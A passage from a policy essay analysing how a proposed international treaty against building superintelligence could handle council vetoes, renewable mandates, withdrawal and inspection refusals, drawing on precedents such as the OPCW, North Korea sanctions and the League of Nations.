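The September draft has a conference of all parties that could take on this role. The November draft by Scher and colleagues has only the executive council and the technical body. It invites all parties to a review conference every three years, but the conference can't overrule the council. The council's members also provide the whole regular budget, so the United States or China could cripple inspections by not paying. A drafter could add a conference with the power to open investigations by a two-thirds vote, and have every party contribute to the budget.

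### Mandates that continue unless members end them

Letting measures continue without renewal is the remedy with the best record. The UN sanctions on North Korea have no end date, but the panel that monitored them needed regular renewal. Russia disliked both but could close only the panel. The sanctions were still in force in November 2026, when the committee in charge amended its list of targets (Mr. Sanctions, *Security Council 1718 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List*, 2026). In Syria, Russia could close the team that needed renewal but not its replacement.

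The drawback is that a government that likes an arrangement can veto ending it, which lawyers call a "reverse veto". The United States and Britain kept broad sanctions on Iraq in place through the 1990s while Russia, France and China pressed to ease them. Russia and China now make a similar complaint about the sanctions on North Korea. The drawback is smaller for inspectors, because a permanent inspection team mostly costs money, while permanent sanctions can hurt a whole population. The treaty could also require regular reviews of the team's methods and let two thirds of all parties disband it.

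A hostile government would then try other routes, such as the budget or, as at the World Trade Organization, appointments. It might also use illegal ones. In April 2018, two months before the OPCW vote, Dutch intelligence caught Russian officers preparing to hack the organisation's networks, as McLeish recounts.

### Limiting the number of vetoes

No major security organisation seems to give its members a fixed number of vetoes, so the idea has no real track record. The closest example is a voluntary pledge from 2015 not to vote against credible action to stop mass atrocities. More than 120 governments have signed it, including Britain and France, which have not cast a veto since 1989. Russia, China and the United States have not signed it.

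If each member had two vetoes a year, it would probably stop using them on minor matters and save them for what it cared about most, which might well be blocking an inspection of its own secret site. Russia needed three vetoes in under four weeks to close the Syria team, so a limit of two might have let Japan's 30-day extension pass. But a limit can't protect a body that one veto can end, and Russia needed only one to close the North Korean panel.

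Opponents could also try to use up a government's vetoes by making the same proposal again and again. Under the November draft, the director-general could do this by proposing a series of slightly different thresholds. The treaty could make one veto cover all similar proposals for six months, but then someone would have to decide which proposals were similar. A limit on the number of vetoes makes most sense for frequent, less important decisions, such as individual exemptions.

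### Leaving the agreement

Even if these remedies work, an outvoted government can still leave. Under Article XV of the November draft, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. It must give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those 12 months, the government must hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it leaves, other countries may still take protective action against it, up to military strikes, if they have credible evidence that it is working towards superintelligence.

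A government angry enough to leave might keep its chips. Scher and colleagues point out that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. They suggest some physical barriers that are not in their draft, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, or chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their licences.

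The draft also doesn't suspend the vote of a council member that has given notice of withdrawal. That member could block every tighter limit for a year while it prepared to leave, and at the historical rate a fixed training ceiling would become three times looser in that time. The council must also approve where the departing member's chips go, and the member could presumably block that too. Suspending a member's vote on the day it gives notice and naming a destination for its chips in advance would fix both problems.

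Exit terms also affect how much power a government has while it remains a member. If China could leave without losing much, it could threaten to do so over any decision it disliked, and the threat would work much like a veto. If leaving meant giving up its whole AI industry, the threat would be weaker, but China would have more reason to insist on a formal veto before it signed.

### Does a blocked council make governments act alone?

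MIRI presents verification and the dispute process as alternatives to military conflict. A veto can remove both while still leaving each party free to take protective action on its own.

A rough calculation shows how this could go wrong. Suppose that a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a rival is running a secret project, and that it would attack if the chance were above 40 percent. A guilty rival would veto an inspection 90 percent of the time and an innocent one, protecting other secrets, 30 percent of the time. After a veto, the chance of a secret project is

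$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.3} \approx 0.56,$$

so the government attacks. In 21 cases out of 100, the rival is innocent and suffers an attack because it refused an inspection. If it couldn't refuse, and inspectors found 90 percent of real projects and never raised a false alarm, a clean report would lower the chance to about 4 percent and the government would have no reason to attack.

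History only partly supports this argument, because governments don't always wait for the results even when an international body can reach decisions. In April 2018 Russia vetoed a new team to investigate chemical attacks in Syria, and four days later the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian government sites. But the United States had also bombed a Syrian air base in April 2017, when the earlier team was still working. In June 2025 the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found Iran in breach of its obligations by a majority vote, and Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites the next day.

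A blocked council is also unlikely to lead the United States or China to bomb the other, because both have nuclear weapons. Weaker countries face a greater risk of attack. Scher and colleagues warn that leaders who fear a rival's secret project could abandon the agreement and try to build superintelligence themselves. Between the United States and China, a veto over inspections therefore seems more likely to restart that race than to cause a war.

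The council might also struggle to stop an attack once it had begun. Under Article XII, protective action must end when the coalition certifies that the dangerous activity has stopped. If the technical body issues that certificate, a council member carrying out the attack could apparently veto it.

### Could overriding a major power be worse?

In February 1933 the assembly of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, voted 42 to 1 to adopt a report that rejected Japan's takeover of Manchuria. Japan cast the only opposing vote, which the League's rules did not count. The next month Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League, and it kept Manchuria.

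Russia lost the 2018 vote at the OPCW but stayed in the organisation, whereas Japan left the League. One likely reason is that the League told Japan to give up something valuable, while the OPCW only investigated Russia's ally. Japan also had little to fear from leaving, because the League's members weren't prepared to fight over Manchuria.

These two cases suggest that members can override a major power fairly safely to gather or publish evidence, but that forcing it to give something up is much more dangerous. If a majority ordered China to close its largest data centre, China might leave and take its chips with it. The other members would have no inspectors there, and they would probably know less about Chinese AI than they did under the veto.

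An inspection falls somewhere in between, since a major power can still refuse to admit inspectors. The treaty could therefore set out in advance what follows a refusal. For example, until the country let the inspection team in, the other members could stop delivering chips to it and inspectors could stop approving its large training runs. Both measures are easy to reverse, and they would give a worried government something to try before it left the agreement or used force.
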